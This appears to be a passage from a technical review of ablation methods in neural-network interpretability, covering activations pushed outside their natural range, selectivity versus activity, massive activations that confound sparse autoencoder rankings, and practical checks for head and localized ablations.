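For localized ablation, the replacement constant can depend on the position. In their tests of single units, Li and Janson fitted separate constants for most token positions but left the first position unchanged, because it holds the same marker in every sentence. If the test on GENERator had also left the first position unchanged, removing the row would have done almost no damage, because nearly all of the row's effect came from that position.

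### Activations outside their usual range

Even a carefully chosen value can put a network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when each unit's value is normal by itself. Suppose the activities of two units, plotted against each other, always lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the second unit's value from the second input into the first gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle. They prove that some patch will move the activities outside their normal region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

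Moving activations outside their normal region is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that no natural input uses. In one of their examples, a layer has four units, and the network outputs class A if the total output of three later neurons is positive. One of these neurons computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B, so this neuron's output is zero for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes to the first class B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron's output rises to 0.5 and the answer changes to A, although the neuron plays no part in recognizing natural examples of A. An ablation could also do damage by activating a neuron like this.

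Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters test an intervention in different contexts and report how far it moves activations from their natural range. For methods that train their interventions, they also propose a penalty that keeps the changed activations close to natural ones with the same intended content. On artificial data, training with this penalty alone lowered a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They say a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

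The distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural one is a poor guide to whether an intervention misleads. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches had relied on them. Among patches that produced the intended answer, distance identified those that relied on the hidden pathways with an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

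Their alternative is to rerun the later layers while holding each neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measure how much of the effect disappears. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

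In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. The share was about 30% in one test of Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen trained patches to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer. These experiments changed answers rather than removing units, but holding later neurons within their usual ranges could also help show how much of an ablation's damage comes from abnormal activity.

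### Selective units and active units

Zeroing changes active units more than quiet ones, which complicates the old dispute about selective units. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether activity helps predict which units matter. For each class, they sorted the units in each layer of an image classifier into 16 equal-sized groups by how selective the units were for the class and how active they were overall. They then zeroed each group and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking.

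In all four networks Hayne and colleagues tested, ablating the group of units with the highest selectivity and activity did the most damage on average. Zeroing this group in one layer of AlexNet lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases, but zeroing any group lowered it by no more than 60 for pictures of juncos, a kind of bird. Few other groups mattered in AlexNet and VGG16. In MobileNetV2, highly active groups consistently mattered, and in ResNet101 ablating some other groups also did considerable damage. Hayne and colleagues suggest that studies by Morcos and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues found only weak links between selectivity and importance because they didn't take activity into account.

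The result may partly reflect how Hayne and colleagues defined the groups. Let x be a unit's average activity on the target class and y its average activity on other classes. Their measure of selectivity is proportional to x − y, and their measure of overall activity is proportional to x + y. These two expressions sum to 2x, so units that score highest on both measures have the highest activity on the target class. They measured the damage on images of that class, where zeroing a unit changes its activity by x on average. The most damaging group therefore contains the units that zeroing changes most on the test images.

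Suppose one unit has activity 1 on bookcases and 0 on everything else, and another has 10 on bookcases and 9 on everything else. Both distinguish bookcases by a difference of 1, but on bookcases, zeroing changes the first by 1 and the second by 10. Replacing each unit's activity with its average on other classes would change both by 1. If overall activity predicted the damage from zeroing but not from this replacement, it did so because zeroing disturbs more active units more. Hayne and colleagues used only zeros, so their results don't show whether highly active units carry more useful information or are just disturbed more by zeroing.

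### Massive activations and sparse features

The most extreme case is massive activations, unusually large values in a few entries of a language model's hidden state. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these values vary little compared with their averages, and that replacing them with their averages barely affected two LLaMA2 models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) treats such results as evidence that the values work like built-in constants. Zeroing one therefore mainly tests whether the model depends on that constant.

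In November 2026, Delisle and Tan showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that massive activations also distort rankings of sparse features. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction from one feature, or from several whose components in other directions cancel out.

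Suppose the activation is (10, 0), where the first number is its size along the main direction. Two features could rebuild it as (5, 12) + (5, −12). Removing features then causes these errors:

| Features removed | Squared error | Part outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 169 | 144 |
| Both | 100 | 0 |

Removing one feature does more damage than removing both, because nothing then cancels the other feature's 12 or −12. The interaction is 100 − 169 − 169 = −238, although the features don't form a chain. The pair of rows in SmolLM2 was similar in that removing the second undid the damage from removing the first, but only one of those rows did much damage when removed alone.

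Many pairs or larger groups of features can rebuild the main direction in this way, so autoencoders trained from different seeds find different ones. Delisle and Tan ranked the features in GPT-2 by the damage from zeroing each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an autoencoder trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of a random 50. This difference didn't appear in two Gemma models, where the main direction accounts for less of the variance.

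Using averages instead of zeros didn't solve the problem. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features had a match when the ranking used zeros, and 4.0% when it used averages. The share rose to 83% when Delisle and Tan left a feature's zeros alone and replaced its positive values with other positive values of the same feature. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the share to only 27.5%. Even when zeros and averages give similar results, those results may therefore reflect the autoencoder instead of the network.

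Delisle and Tan also removed the top 50 features together from Qwen-2.5-7B. They repeated this with only the part of each feature along the main direction, and again with only the part outside it. Comparing the increases in loss with the sums from separate removals gives:

| What was removed | Sum of separate increases | Joint increase | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole features | 5.50 | 5.65 | +0.15 |
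| Parts along the main direction | 0.28 | 4.43 | +4.16 |
| Parts outside it | 5.07 | 1.98 | −3.09 |

The effects of removing whole features look almost additive, but the parts along the main direction and the parts outside it have large interactions with opposite signs. Each feature supplies only some of the main direction, so removing that part from one feature hardly matters, but removing it from all 50 does. The parts outside the main direction partly cancel each other, so removing them together does less damage than the separate removals suggest. The comparison is approximate because Delisle and Tan had to use a different number format for the joint runs.

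They solve this by subtracting the main direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. In the models with the problem, this raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing autoencoder, it is enough to rank only the features that don't overlap with the main direction. In GPT-2, this raised the share to 77.5%, and the average damage from removing a top feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013.

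### Checks for joint and localized ablations

Experimenters first need to check that their code removes the intended unit. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer and multiplies them by a single matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed one twelfth of the result after this mixing, so it removed part of every head instead of one whole head. On a copying task, the damage from this method had a correlation of only 0.057 with the damage from removing heads correctly, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. An experimenter can catch this error by checking that the chosen head's output is zero before the mixing and that the other heads in the layer haven't changed.

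Choosing units and measuring the effect of removing them on the same inputs exaggerates that effect. Huang chose five heads using 100 examples and tested them on 100 others, where removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average. The average was 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. Testing on new inputs is even more important in a search for interacting pairs, because the search picks the largest of thousands of results. Removing the random control units should also change the activations by about as much as removing the chosen units does.

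Testing an unrelated task helps show whether ablated heads have a specific role or whether ablating them disrupts the network generally. Ablating Huang's five heads hurt copying more than arithmetic, but in a larger repeat the difference was well within the range that ablating random heads could produce.

The experimenter should repeat all the ablated runs with a second replacement value and check that the interaction keeps the same sign. The second value should come from inputs that lack the information under study, unlike the average in the experiment with head 3. If the signs differ, gradually moving the units from their normal outputs to each replacement can show where the interaction appears. If the units are sparse features, the test should also include their closest matches in an autoencoder trained from another seed.

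A localized ablation should use a value that is normal for the chosen location. In aircraft photographs, a channel that responds to sky may be much more active at the top of the image than in the middle. Replacing its value at the top with its average over the whole image would remove information and insert a value that is unusual there. Using an average over many images at the same location avoids inserting an unusual value. In a language model, the first token position needs a separate test, as the row in GENERator showed.
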